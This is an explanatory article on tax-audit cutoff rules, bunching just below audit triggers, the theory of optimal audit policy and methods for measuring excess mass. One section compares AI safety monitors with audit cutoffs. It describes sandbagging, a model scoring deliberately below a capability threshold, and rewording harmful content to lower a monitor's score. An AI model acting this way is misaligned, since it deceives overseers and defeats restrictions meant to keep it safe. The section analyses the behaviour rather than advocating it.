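# Audit cutoff rules and clustering just short of the trigger

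## What an audit cutoff is and why reports cluster beside it

An audit cutoff is the value of a reported figure at which the chance of an audit jumps. Authorities use cutoffs when they rely on figures that other people report and cannot check them all. A shopkeeper knows what the shop took last year, but the tax office sees only the number on the return and has to send someone through the books to learn more. *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, compares 58 tax administrations and reports that such work occupies close to 30% of staff on average. The office therefore has to choose whom to audit, and it does so partly based on what the return contains.

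Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, define "audit rules" as the criteria for choosing whom to audit, which split taxpayers into a high-risk and a low-risk pool. Under a cutoff rule, a taxpayer's pool depends on which side of the cutoff one reported number falls. The safe side is the one where an audit is less likely, and the audit gap is the difference in the chance of an audit between the two sides. A return on the safe side can still be audited, since 63.8% of the administrations in the OECD's *Tax Administration 2024* (2024) run some audits at random.

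People who know where the cutoff is can respond to it. When they do, the usual sign is bunching, which means that more reports fall just on the safe side of the cutoff than would in a smooth distribution.

### A worked example

For a hypothetical firm, an audit costs 10,000, including advisers' fees, staff time and any amount the auditors find it owes. The chance of an audit is 20% above the cutoff and 5% below it, so the expected cost is 2,000 above and 500 below. Reporting just below the cutoff therefore saves an expected 1,500, and any firm in this position that can move its figure below the cutoff for less than that will do so.

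Now suppose the cutoff is a turnover of 1,000,000, getting under it saves a firm 1,500, and hiding turnover costs 5% of the amount hidden. A firm at 1,010,000 pays 500 to get under the cutoff and comes out 1,000 ahead. A firm at 1,030,000 would pay 1,500 and break even. A firm at 1,050,000 would pay 2,500, so it reports its true turnover. If every band of 10,000 contains 20 firms, about 60 firms with turnover between 1,000,000 and 1,030,000 will report just under the cutoff. They won't report much less than that, because reporting 900,000 saves the same 1,500 as reporting 999,000 but costs far more.

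The excess mass is the surplus of reports below the cutoff, and the missing mass is the shortfall in the strip above it. Both are measured against the counterfactual distribution, which is an estimate of how reports would be spread if there were no cutoff.

The invented audit chances are plausible. In a 2019 World Bank survey of Italian firms cited by Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 9.9% of firms with fewer than 20 employees reported a tax inspection in the previous twelve months, compared with 18% of those with more than 100. Most audits also lead to an adjustment. The share was about 60% in 2023, on the OECD's average for 40 jurisdictions.

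*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024), a later version of the same Italian study, uses a model in which an audit hurts only firms that have hidden income. The expected penalty is $p\gamma\tau(y-d)$, where $p$ is the chance of an audit, $\gamma$ a penalty factor greater than one, $\tau$ the tax rate, $y$ the true income and $d$ the declared income. With a tax rate of 20% and a penalty factor of 3, a firm hiding 50,000 would owe 30,000 if audited. A 15-percentage-point lower chance of an audit is therefore worth 4,500 to that firm, and nothing to an honest firm in this model. But audits also bring fees and lost working days, which give honest firms a reason to stay on the safe side of the cutoff too. Bunching therefore shows that firms want to avoid audits, but further evidence is needed to show that they are evading tax.

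### Cutoffs that point up and cutoffs that point down

In the example, the authority examines large figures more closely, and reports cluster below the cutoff. Some rules based on company size work the same way. Spanish companies expect stricter enforcement once they report more than €6 million in revenue, and US auditors have used a similar cutoff based on company assets. When banks must report cash deposits above a set size to the authorities, customers also have an incentive to stay below the cutoff, and they can do so by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits.

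Other authorities look harder at small figures, because a low reported income looks like evasion. Reports above the cutoff are then safe from audit, and normally so are reports exactly at it. *Who is audited?* (Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura, 2017) describes a simple version used in a laboratory experiment. Each player has a true income between 0 and 1,000 yen and pays 20% tax on the income they report. Reports under 750 yen are audited with probability one third, and higher reports, including those of exactly 750, are never audited. An audited player pays three times the tax evaded.

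A player with a true income of 900 who reports 750 saves 30 yen in tax at no risk. Reporting 740 would save 32 yen, but the expected penalty is also 32 (a third of 96), leaving no expected gain. The player's best report is therefore exactly 750, and in theory everyone with a true income above 750 reports 750. A player with a true income of 600 cannot report 750 without overpaying, and gains nothing on average from hiding income, since each yen of tax evaded carries an expected penalty of one yen.

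Under a size rule, every firm that moves to the cutoff lowers its reported figure. Under a low-income rule, some people raise their reported income to the cutoff to escape the higher audit risk below it, while others lower theirs to the cutoff because they will not be audited there. A rule such as Italy's, which gave each small firm its own revenue figure to reach, could therefore in principle raise or lower the total that firms declare. The size of the cluster does not show how many reports were raised and how many were lowered.

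Some rules combine both directions. Di Gregorio and Paradisi cite a 2006 OECD account of tax offices in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States that would audit businesses whose accounting ratios fell outside a range for their sector. Such a range has a cutoff at each end, with the safe side in the middle.

### Disclosed and secret cutoffs

A cutoff is disclosed if taxpayers know it before they report. With a secret cutoff, they may know that the authority has some rule but not where the chance of an audit jumps. Di Gregorio and Paradisi model this by assuming that firms perceive the same intermediate risk on both sides of a secret cutoff, so they gain nothing by reporting on one side rather than the other. Taxpayers respond to the difference in audit risk that they believe exists, and the true difference affects their reports only to the extent that they have learned it.

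Tax offices often keep their exact audit criteria confidential so that taxpayers cannot act on them, but firms still learn a fair amount from their own past audits, other firms, auditors and banks, as Eberhartinger, Safaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Risk Profiling in Tax Audit Case Selection Rewarded?*. Arrangements like Lithuania's fall between secrecy and full disclosure. According to the OECD, the Lithuanian tax office rates taxpayers on 36 criteria for its own use and shows each company a similar profile of 21. A company can see what counts against it and change that, without necessarily learning what combination would trigger an audit.

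### What changes at the cutoff, and how people respond

Economists also study bunching at points where the tax itself jumps. Suppose the rate on all of a firm's profits rises from 20% to 21% once profits reach 100,000. Crossing that point costs the firm about 1,000, even if it reports honestly. At an audit cutoff, the tax due on a given income is the same on both sides, and only the chance of an audit changes. In practice, though, a single size limit may trigger more audits, more paperwork and a different tax treatment, and then bunching below it is weak evidence about the effect of audits in particular. Di Gregorio and Paradisi's analysis therefore requires that only audit risk change at the Italian cutoff.

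A firm that leaves invoices out of its accounts to stay under the cutoff makes a reporting response, meaning it changes what it reports. If it turns away customers in December instead, it makes a real response, because it changes what it does. Dating a December invoice in January does not fit neatly into either category. Both responses put firms in the same place under the cutoff, but the first reduces tax revenue and the second reduces economic output. Like the firm that turns away customers, a bank customer who splits a cash deposit has not misreported anything.

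Timing helps distinguish changes in production from changes in reporting. Where one cutoff applies to everyone and stays the same for years, firms can plan their production around it. The Italian firms learned their cutoffs only after the year's business was over, when they could still adjust their reports but not their sales.

### How common such rules are

The OECD's surveys do not count cutoffs as such, so the evidence on how widely tax authorities use them is indirect. It is best for rules based on size. In 2023, 86.2% of the 58 administrations in the OECD's comparison had a special office or programme for large taxpayers, and all of these offices and programmes carried out audits. On average they handled 2.7% of corporate taxpayers and had about 60% of their staff on audit and other verification work, twice the share in tax administrations as a whole. The main criterion for putting a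 company in such a programme is turnover, followed by its sector and the amount of tax it pays, according to the previous edition of the comparison. A growing company can thus expect eventually to move into a much more closely watched group, but it may not be able to predict when. Indonesia, for example, assigned firms to regional offices for medium-sized taxpayers by a formula that outsiders do not know.

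Kamijo and colleagues quote an older and vaguer statement about rules aimed at low reports. It comes from a 1998 survey article by the economist James Andreoni and co-authors, who had worked with the US federal tax authority and several state ones. They wrote that many agencies "apparently do establish cut-off points" and concentrate their audits on the returns below them.

Di Gregorio and Paradisi infer that tax authorities rely widely on cutoffs, because half of 58 national authorities surveyed in 2017 used risk profiling, the scoring of taxpayers by how likely they are to evade, to automate the choice of cases. (Eberhartinger and colleagues give half of 53, from a different OECD publication.) The inference seems too quick. Some risk profiling does use fixed rules, as in Ireland, where the system scores taxpayers according to which rules they break. But an office can also rank everyone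 by score and audit from the top down, much as Australia's tax office ranks privately held businesses by international tax risk to decide which cases come first. Under a ranking, the lowest score that leads to an audit depends on everyone else's returns and on how many auditors are free, so nobody can aim for it in advance.

Disclosed cutoffs and targets seem much rarer. Di Gregorio and Paradisi's examples outside Italy are published industry benchmarks in Australia, profit-margin targets in Greece, effective tax rates by sector introduced in Mexico in June 2021, and older schemes in France and Israel that taxed small businesses on presumed income.

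### From the taxpayer to an AI model

Developers of AI models use automated checks that resemble a cutoff rule. A monitor, often another model, scores each output on, for example, how harmful or deceptive it appears. A score at or above a fixed flag level raises an alarm or, during training, brings a penalty. Is a model facing such a flag level in the same position as the firm with a turnover of 1,010,000?

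The true figure corresponds to the quality the developer cares about, which is how harmful the output really is or, on a test of ability, how well the model could do. The report corresponds to the output the monitor sees and the score that output receives. The audit corresponds to whatever follows a flag, such as a person reading the transcript, a restriction on the model's use, or a deduction from the reward in training.

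Tests of ability are the closest match. Suppose a developer restricts any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous skills, and a model that could score 70% deliberately scores 48%. This is called sandbagging, and it is a reporting response, like the missing invoices. Harmful outputs are a looser match because the output is both the conduct and the report. A model that gives a milder answer has made a real response, quite possibly the one the developer wanted. If it gives the same harmful content in words that the monitor scores lower, only the report has changed.

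The model and the firm also have different information. A firm can calculate its turnover from its own books, but a model usually cannot see the monitor's score before it answers, so it would have to guess how close it is to the flag level. If the prompt states that level, the cutoff is disclosed. Training does not disclose the level, but it can include many thousands of scored outputs, which give the model far more experience of the penalty than any taxpayer gets of audits.

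The firm keeps its report below the cutoff because an audit would cost it money. A model that reads about a limit in its prompt may have nothing comparable at stake. A model in training doesn't need to weigh anything, because the procedure makes outputs that earned more reward more likely. But a penalty above the flag level gives no reason to stop just below it, because an output that scores close to zero also avoids the penalty. The firm stays near its cutoff because it loses something with every further step down. The same applies to a model only if it also loses something by scoring lower, for instance because the same training rewards a quality that tends to raise the monitor's score.

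## Theory: why an authority would use a cutoff and who ends up at it

Evaders can learn from a published cutoff how little income they can report without being audited, so an authority that uses one needs some advantage to offset the bunching. Reinganum and Wilde (1985) identified such an advantage in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*. Earlier models of tax evasion had assumed that everyone faces the same chance of an audit, whatever their return contains. The paper compared these random audits with a rule under which a low reported income triggers an audit and a sufficiently high one does not. It found that for every random rule, some cutoff rule serves the authority at least as well. When taxes and fines were fixed amounts, cutoff rules were also the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

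Auditing low reports has an advantage because people who lie to the tax office understate their income. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100. Auditing reports of 20 deters everyone earning more than 20 who might have reported 20, while auditing reports of 95 deters only the few people who earn more than 95. An office with a limited number of auditors therefore deters more underreporting by assigning them to low reports.

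### The cheapest way to make honesty pay

Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, describes a simple version in which the tax office audits every report below the cutoff and none above it. But an audit need not be certain to keep taxpayers honest. *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies* (Sanchez and Sobel, 1993) solves the problem for a tax office that takes the tax law as given and wants to collect as much as it can. *Optimal income tax enforcement in the presence of tax avoidance* (Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen, 2017) summarises the result, which is that under general conditions the office should audit reports below the cutoff just often enough to make truthful reporting worthwhile, and never audit the others. The result assumes that taxpayers are risk-neutral (they care only about the average outcome), that the penalty is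 a fixed multiple of the tax evaded, and that the office announces its rule in advance and keeps to it.

Let $\pi$ be the total that a caught evader pays per unit of tax evaded, back tax included, and let $p$ be the chance of an audit. Someone who evades one unit of tax saves that unit for certain and expects to pay $p\pi$, so the expected gain is $1 - p\pi$. Evasion is no longer profitable on average once $p$ reaches $1/\pi$. The laboratory game of Kamijo and colleagues uses this rule. The required chance doesn't depend on how much a person earns or hides, so a single audit rate is enough to deter anyone from filing a given report falsely. This rule assumes that an audit always finds the truth. If audits uncovered hidden income only half the time, the office would have to run twice as many.

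Suppose incomes run evenly from 0 to 100, the tax rate is 30%, $\pi$ is 2.5 and the cutoff is 60. The office audits 40% of the reports below 60. Everyone who earns less than 60 reports truthfully, and everyone who earns more reports exactly 60. Since 60% of taxpayers fall below the cutoff, the office audits 24% of all taxpayers. It collects 12.6 per head of the 15 due, with 5.4 coming from people below the cutoff and 7.2 from people at it.

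If the office instead picked the same 24% of taxpayers at random, they would expect to pay only 0.6 for each unit of tax they evaded, so everyone would report zero. The office would collect only the 9 per head that its audits brought in. The table compares these rules with three others.

| Audit rule | Share of taxpayers audited | What people report | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of reports below 60 | 24% | The truth up to 60, then 60 | 12.6 |
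| All reports below 60 | 60% | The truth up to 60, then 60 | 12.6 |
| Random 24% | 24% | Zero | 9 |
| Random 40% | 40% | The truth | 15 |
| 40% of reports above 60 | 0% | Zero | 0 |

Why stop at 60? Imagine 100 of these taxpayers, one at each level of income. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 brings one more person into the range that the office audits, at a cost of 0.4 audits on average. The 40 or so people above the cutoff each report 1 more and pay 0.3 more, which makes 12 in all, or 30 per audit. Raising it from 10 to 11 also costs 0.4 audits but moves about 90 people, so it brings in 67.5 per audit. In general, an extra audit at income $y$ yields

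$$\pi\,T'(y)\,\frac{1-F(y)}{f(y)},$$

where $T'(y)$ is the tax rate on the next unit of income, $F(y)$ the share of people who earn less than $y$, and $f(y)$ the density of people at $y$. Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, call this expression without the $\pi$ the enforcement index.

When the index falls as income rises, as it does here, the office should start at the bottom and raise the cutoff until its budget runs out or another audit would cost more than it brings in. An office whose audits cost 30 each would stop at 60. Under a steeply progressive tax, the index can rise with income instead. A cutoff in the middle may then not be the best choice, and an office that sorts taxpayers into groups does better to audit some groups at every level of reported income and leave others alone. Sanchez and Sobel's general solution can also go beyond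 a single cutoff, dividing reports into as many as three groups. They also found that the government gives the tax office a smaller budget than the office would like.

The last row of the table, which is relevant to rules based on size, shows that if the office audits high reports and leaves low ones alone, everyone in this model reports zero and the office collects nothing. The theory therefore justifies cutoffs above which reports are safe from audit, but it gives no reason to watch large reports more closely, as Spain does. Di Gregorio and Paradisi suggest a more practical motive: one audit of a large business is likely to bring in more than audits of several small ones.

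### Honest people get the audits and high earners get the discount

In the worked example, the audits find no underreporting, because people who report less than 60 are telling the truth and those who underreport all report 60, which the office never audits. The audits' only benefit is that they discourage people with higher incomes from reporting less than 60.

The office audits reports below the cutoff, even though those audits bring in nothing, because people would start reporting less if it moved its auditors to the reports of 60. An outsider who judged the office by what its audits bring in would think it badly run. People who report 60 earn 80 on average and so hide 20, and an audit of one of them would bring in 15. Actual tax offices clearly don't follow the pure rule, since most of their audits lead to an adjustment.

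The economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel studied an authority that could set taxes and fines as well as audits. Their best system, as the Caltech article describes it, pays a rebate to people whose audits show they told the truth, so honest taxpayers would welcome an audit. Border didn't expect legislators to adopt this, partly because honest people who weren't audited would get nothing.

The rule also favours high incomes. Someone who earns 60 pays 18, or 30%, and someone who earns 100 also pays 18, or 18%. All of the missing 2.4 per head stays with the top 40% of earners. Giving the authority more powers doesn't necessarily fix this. According to Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen, Chander and Wilde showed in 1998 that when one authority chooses taxes, fines and audits together, and fines are as high as they can be, the taxes people actually pay are still regressive.

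Separate cutoffs for different groups can reduce this bias, as Marchese and Privileggi note in *The Cutoff Policy of Taxation When Taxpayers are Risk Averse*, citing earlier work by Scotchmer. Suppose the office can tell from taxpayers' occupations which half earn less than 50 and which earn more. It gives the lower group a cutoff of 30 and the higher group one of 80. It still audits 24% of all taxpayers, but revenue rises from 12.6 to 13.8 per head. Someone who earns 100 now pays 24 instead of 18. Within each group, though, the highest earners still get the largest discount, and someone in the lower group who earns 49 pays 9 instead of 14.7. A rule like Italy's takes the same idea much further by giving each firm its own cutoff.

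### When audits deter only in part

An office that wants complete honesty below the cutoff has to audit many people. If the chance of an audit were 10%, about the inspection rate among small Italian firms, evaders who were caught would have to pay ten times the tax they evaded for honesty to be the better choice. The pure model also predicts that nobody reports more than the cutoff, which is hard to reconcile with firms that report millions more than they need to.

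Di Gregorio and Paradisi deal with both difficulties by adding a cost of hiding income to the expected penalty. A firm with true income $y$ that declares $d$ ends up with

$$y-\tau d-\tau\gamma p(d)(y-d)-c(y-d),$$

where $\tau$ is again the tax rate, $\gamma$ the penalty factor (the same quantity as $\pi$ above) and $c$ the cost of hiding. Hiding the first unit costs almost nothing and each further unit costs more than the last. With one audit chance $p$ for all reports, a firm hides income until the cost of hiding one more unit equals the expected saving, $\tau(1-p\gamma)$. Every firm that earns enough hides the same amount, and a higher chance of an audit makes that amount smaller without bringing it to zero.

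In this example, the tax rate is 30%, the penalty factor is 2 and hiding an amount $e$ costs a firm $e^2/200$, so hiding another unit costs $e/100$. If the audit chance is 30%, each hidden unit saves an expected 0.12, and firms hide 12. If the audit chance is 5%, each hidden unit saves an expected 0.27, and firms hide 27. The authority now sets a cutoff at 100, with a 30% audit chance below it and a 5% chance from 100 upwards.

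A firm that earns 105 can report 93 and face the higher risk, or report 100 and face the lower one. Hiding 12 at the higher risk leaves it 0.72 better off than honesty would. Hiding 5 at the lower risk leaves it 1.225 better off, so it reports 100. The firm that is indifferent hides the amount $\tilde e$ for which

$$0.27\,\tilde e-\frac{\tilde e^{2}}{200}=0.72,$$

which gives about 2.8. All firms that earn between 102.8 and 127 therefore report 100.

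| True income | Report with the cutoff | Compared with a 30% audit chance for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 0 | The same |
| 12 to 102.8 | Income minus 12 | The same |
| 102.8 to 112 | 100 | Up to 9.2 more |
| 112 to 127 | 100 | Up to 15 less |
| Above 127 | Income minus 27 | 15 less |

No firm reports between 90.8 and 100, because any firm that would have done so moves up to the cutoff instead. If there is one firm for each unit of income, the cluster at 100 contains about 24 firms, of which 9 raised their reports and 15 lowered them. Firms with higher incomes don't move to the cutoff, but they also lower their reports. An observer can't see this loss in the cluster, because a firm that reports 130 looks the same whether it earns 142 or 157.

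A higher tax rate widens the range of incomes that end up at the cutoff. At a 40% rate, the range runs from about 103.8 to 136. Easier evasion also widens it, and both changes increase the number of firms that report zero. Di Gregorio and Paradisi can therefore test the model by checking whether there is more bunching where taxes are higher or evasion is easier.

Does the cutoff raise the total that firms declare? That depends on how many of them earn far more than the cutoff. With one firm per unit of income, the firms that raise their reports add 42 in all. If the highest income is 120, the others take away 32 and the total rises. If incomes run on to 150, they take away about 458. Di Gregorio and Paradisi give a general condition under which some cutoff rule raises declared income and needs fewer audits than a single audit chance for everyone:

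$$e>\frac{1-F(\hat y+e)}{f(\hat y+e)}.$$

$e$ is the amount that firms hide when all face the same chance of an audit, and $\hat y$ is the cutoff. The numerator counts the firms that will declare less once audits above the cutoff become rarer, and the denominator reflects how many firms are close enough to move up. In the example, $e$ is 12. The right-hand side is 8 when the highest income is 120 and 38 when it is 150. The calculation leaves out the revenue from audits, which the authors consider small for small businesses.

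Nobody can observe $e$ or the distribution of true incomes in practice, so Di Gregorio and Paradisi also derive a test that needs only declared incomes. It applies when an authority that already has a cutoff widens the audit gap and declared income rises. If each further widening raises declared income by less than the one before, the original gap must have raised it too, so the original rule was better than no cutoff. The inference requires that audits be scarce, that the audit chance below the cutoff not rise too much compared with the fall above it, and that incomes not thin out too quickly above the cutoff.

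Without the scarcity condition, the test can give the wrong answer. In the example with a top income of 120, if the audit chance above the cutoff is 25% instead of 5%, firms declare 1.5 less in total than they would with a 30% chance for everyone. Lowering the chance above the cutoff from 25% to 5% raises the total by almost 12. Someone who saw only this increase would wrongly conclude that the cutoff had already been worth having at 25%. Audits are hardly scarce when the starting chance is 30%, and the condition is easier to accept for the small Italian firms to which Di Gregorio and Paradisi apply their test.

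### If the authority cannot bind itself

The cutoff rule requires an office to keep auditing people it believes are honest while ignoring others it knows are hiding income, so the office may not want to follow the rule once the returns are in. *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) drops the assumption that the office commits to a rule in advance and lets it respond to the reports it receives. In its model, the office still puts less effort into checking higher reports, but the effort declines gradually, so there is no cutoff to aim at. People with higher incomes under-report less than people with lower incomes, the reverse of what happens under the cutoff rule.

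A simpler model shows how much a tax office gains from being able to commit to an audit rate in advance. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) allows only two levels of income. Suppose that half of taxpayers have the high income and owe 10 more in tax than the rest, that a caught liar pays 25 in back tax and fine, and that an audit costs the office 5. An office that can commit audits 40% of reports of low income. Nobody lies, and the office audits 20% of all taxpayers.

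An office that can't commit to audits in advance has no reason to audit if everyone is honest. It breaks even on an audit only when one low report in five is false, because it then expects to collect 5. In equilibrium, a quarter of high earners lie, which makes one low report in five false. The office audits 40% of low reports, as before, but there are now more of them, so it has to audit 25% of taxpayers. It also loses revenue to the liars it misses.

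Now suppose the office makes no promise and can afford to audit only 22% of taxpayers. If enough high earners lie to make audits worthwhile, there are too many low reports for the office to audit 40% of them. Lying is then profitable, so every high earner lies, although a promise to audit just 20% of taxpayers would have made everyone honest. Graetz and colleagues found more generally that a binding budget usually leads to total noncompliance. The US tax authority seemed to face such a budget. In 1979 it matched returns with other records and found 9.4 million cases of under-reporting, but it investigated only 3.6 million of them, even though the investigations brought in ten times what they cost.

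Real authorities differ in how well they can commit to an audit rule. In the 1980s the US authority kept the formula that scored returns for audit secret, and the Caltech article gives this as a reason for dropping the assumption of commitment. The authority's automatic comparison of returns with employers' statements came much closer to commitment, because everyone knew that reporting a wage below the employer's figure would set off an audit. A law that exempts reports above a published figure from audit, like the Italian one, also commits the office. Bunching at such a figure suggests that taxpayers trust the exemption.

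### Taxpayers who dislike risk

Risk-neutral taxpayers in the pure model either hide everything they safely can or hide nothing. Risk-averse taxpayers, who accept a lower average outcome for certainty, hide an amount in between. When the audit chance is slightly below $1/\pi$, they hide a little, because a small gamble at favourable odds is worth taking. An authority that falls slightly short of full deterrence therefore loses less than the pure model implies.

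Risk aversion also changes who moves to the cutoff. Marchese and Privileggi treat the cutoff as an offer of insurance. A taxpayer can file the usual return and risk an audit, or pay a fixed extra amount and avoid one for certain. They find that only people in a middle range of risk aversion accept the offer.

Their formulas can be applied to an example with a tax rate of 40%, an audit chance of 5% and a total payment of three times the evaded tax, in which everyone would report 50 if there were no offer. The less risk-averse people in this group are rich and hide most of their income, while the more risk-averse are poorer and hide little. In the table, a higher coefficient of relative risk aversion means a stronger dislike of risk.

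| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | True income behind a report of 50 | Most the person would pay to avoid the audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 191 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 138 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 89 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 63 | 2.4 |

If the authority asks for 12 on top of the usual tax, the people in the second and third rows accept. The timid refuse because they have hidden too little to be worth insuring. The person with an income of 200, the richest evader in the table, also refuses, because the risk doesn't bother them enough. Under risk neutrality, by contrast, the people with the most to hide go to the cutoff. A cluster at a real cutoff may therefore leave out some of the worst evasion.

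It is also less clear that a cutoff is still the best rule. Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen cite a 1989 result by Mookherjee and Png that the best audit chance may sometimes rise with declared income when taxpayers are risk-averse. In Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen's own model, people can buy tax-avoidance schemes as well as evade, and they feel shame if an audit exposes them. The audit chance needed to keep them honest never rises with declared income, but it can fall gradually. A fixed amount of shame helps deter a small fraud but does much less to deter a large one, so the lowest reports need the most auditing.

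### Cutoffs calculated from data that taxpayers supply

Separate cutoffs for different groups raised revenue in the earlier example because the office knew which group each taxpayer belonged to. Often it has to rely on what taxpayers report. The Italian cutoffs, for instance, depend on the costs, staff and premises that firms declare.

Suppose people in the example can choose their own group. Everyone who earns more than 30 claims to belong to the lower group and reports 30, and revenue falls from 13.8 to 7.65 per head. That is well below the 12.6 that a single cutoff of 60 would raise, although the office also leaves half its audits unused.

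Hämäläinen and colleagues work out how to prevent this. They give the authority two tools, a full audit of profits and a cheaper check of the data that place a firm in its group. If the check finds false data, a full audit follows. Their main result is that the authority must examine reports up to the highest cutoff in any group, with one tool or the other, because firms from stricter groups could escape by filing any report it leaves unexamined. Both tools deter at the same rate, $1/\pi$.

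In the example, the office would have to verify the group membership of 40% of the people in the lower group who report between 30 and 80. Everyone in the lower group who earns more than 30 reports exactly 30, so the checks fall on 8% of all taxpayers. Two cutoffs bring in 1.2 more per taxpayer than one, so they are worth having only if a check costs less than 15. If checks cost more, the office would do better to ignore the groups and keep one cutoff for everyone.

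The loss from falsification can be large even when checks are cheap. Hämäläinen and colleagues calibrate an example with three groups in which a data check costs 3% of a full audit. On their scale, unpaid tax is 0.151 if the authority ignores the data and would be 0.140 if everyone declared the data truthfully. When firms can falsify the data and the authority makes the best use of checks, unpaid tax is 0.148. About two thirds of the benefit is lost, partly because the checks take up 9.5% of the budget. In the best rule for this case, two of the three groups share a cutoff. If the authority trusts the data without checks, unpaid tax rises to 0.186, considerably worse than if it ignored the data.

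The model also predicts that, if the checks are adequate, firms' reported profits will still cluster at their group's cutoff, but firms will have no reason to cluster in the data that determine their group. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore interpret bunching below size limits, or firms relabelling expenses to qualify for favourable treatment, as a possible sign that the authority checks too little.

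### An argument for the jump itself

The arguments so far favor a cutoff because it saves audits. *Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches* (Hungerman, 2021) gives a reason that doesn't depend on the cost of audits or on any value in honesty itself. An income tax discourages work because it takes part of each extra unit earned. Someone who earns more than the cutoff but reports exactly the cutoff pays no tax on the next unit, so the tax no longer discourages that person from earning it.

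Suppose a worker earns 10 an hour, and working $l$ hours imposes a burden worth $l^2/2$ in money. Under a 30% tax with full enforcement, the worker keeps 7 an hour and works 7 hours. Earnings are 70, tax is 21, and after subtracting the burden of the work, the worker is 24.5 better off than if idle. If the authority instead enforces truthful reporting only up to 70, the worker works 10 hours, earns 100 and reports 70. The government still collects 21, and the worker's gain rises to 29.

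Much of this still holds when hiding income is costly and audits are imperfect. People who still report exactly the cutoff decide how much to work without regard to the tax rate, although the cost of hiding income may lead them to work somewhat less. The tax still discourages work among people who report above or below the cutoff, so more bunching can mean a more efficient tax system. In Hungerman's simulations, a system with a jump in enforcement can produce higher overall welfare than an evasion-free flat-rate tax that raises the same revenue.

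This conclusion applies only to jumps in enforcement. Hungerman contrasts it with work by Benjamin Lockwood, who found that bunching lowers welfare where the tax rate jumps. If people bunch by earning less, a larger cluster means more lost output. An observer who sees only the cluster can't tell whether it reflects waste or efficiency.

The argument also does not establish that evasion is the best way to get the benefit. The worker in the example would work the same 10 hours, without evading, if the law capped the tax at 21. Hungerman's basic measure of welfare adds up gains regardless of who receives them, and under the cutoff rule the largest gains go to the highest earners. If a government could collect more from those earners by other means, the extra output must be weighed against the tax they no longer pay.

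## How excess reports near a cutoff are measured

Economists cannot observe how firms would have reported without a cutoff, so they estimate it from reports further from the cutoff, which it should not have affected. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed a method for doing this that others have since used at audit cutoffs in Spain and the United States. They studied Pakistan's income tax, where crossing a bracket limit raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees in tax, so people had a strong reason to stay just below the limit.

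### The procedure

Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, describes how to measure excess reports when the safe side is below the cutoff, as under a size rule. The researcher counts the reports in narrow bins of equal width, leaves out a window around the cutoff wide enough to cover both the cluster and the gap, and fits a smooth curve to the remaining counts. This curve, extended across the window, is the counterfactual distribution.

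One regression does the fitting:

$$c_j=\sum_{i=0}^{p}\beta_i\,(z_j)^i+\sum_{k=z_L}^{z_U}\gamma_k\,\mathbf{1}[z_j=k]+\nu_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of reports in bin $j$, $z_j$ the value of the reported figure in that bin, and $p$ the order of the polynomial. The window runs from $z_L$ to $z_U$. Each bin inside it has its own term $\gamma_k$, which absorbs that bin's whole count, so those bins have no influence on the curve. The counterfactual count $\hat c_j$ is the polynomial part alone. With the cutoff at $z^*$, the excess mass $\hat B$ and the missing mass $\hat M$ are

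$$\hat B=\sum_{j=z_L}^{z^*}(c_j-\hat c_j),\qquad \hat M=\sum_{j>z^*}^{z_U}(\hat c_j-c_j).$$

The researcher can usually choose the lower end of the window by eye, because clusters tend to be sharp. The upper end is harder to choose because the gap fades out gradually. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a 2012 draft, chose it by whether the resulting counterfactual "looks credible". In the later version, the researcher starts with a narrow window and widens it a little at a time, refitting the curve, until the excess mass equals the missing mass. The two must be equal if every report in the cluster came from above the cutoff.

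Researchers calculate the standard errors by resampling. In each of many rounds, they draw at random from the residuals $\nu_j$, add them to the fitted counts to make an artificial distribution, and repeat the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of these estimates. It reflects random scatter around the curve, but not the risk that the curve has the wrong shape, so Kleven and Waseem also try polynomials of higher and lower order.

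### A worked example

Suppose a tax office audits firms more often above a turnover of 1,000,000, and a researcher sorts firms into bins of 10,000. The first bin, from 900,000 to 910,000, contains 120 firms. Except near the cutoff, the counts follow a straight line, falling by two firms per bin to 82 in the bin that ends at 1,100,000. That line is enough for the counterfactual here, though studies normally use a polynomial of order four or five.

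| Turnover (thousands) | Firms counted | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970–980 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 980–990 | 124 | 104 | +20 |
| 990–1,000 | 182 | 102 | +80 |
| 1,000–1,010 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 1,010–1,020 | 68 | 98 | −30 |
| 1,020–1,030 | 76 | 96 | −20 |
| 1,030–1,040 | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| 1,040–1,050 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The researcher doesn't know in advance that the gap ends at 1,040,000. If the window ends too early, the fit includes some of the depleted bins, which pull the line down. The excess mass then looks too large and the missing mass too small.

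| Window (thousands) | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 980–1,010 | 106.6 | 36.4 |
| 980–1,020 | 103.5 | 66.0 |
| 980–1,030 | 101.2 | 87.7 |
| 980–1,040 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The two match at the fourth attempt, with 100 firms in the cluster that would otherwise have reported more than 1,000,000.

To turn this count into a distance, the researcher divides it by the counterfactual density at the cutoff, $\hat h_0(z^*)$, which is about 100 firms per 10,000 of turnover:

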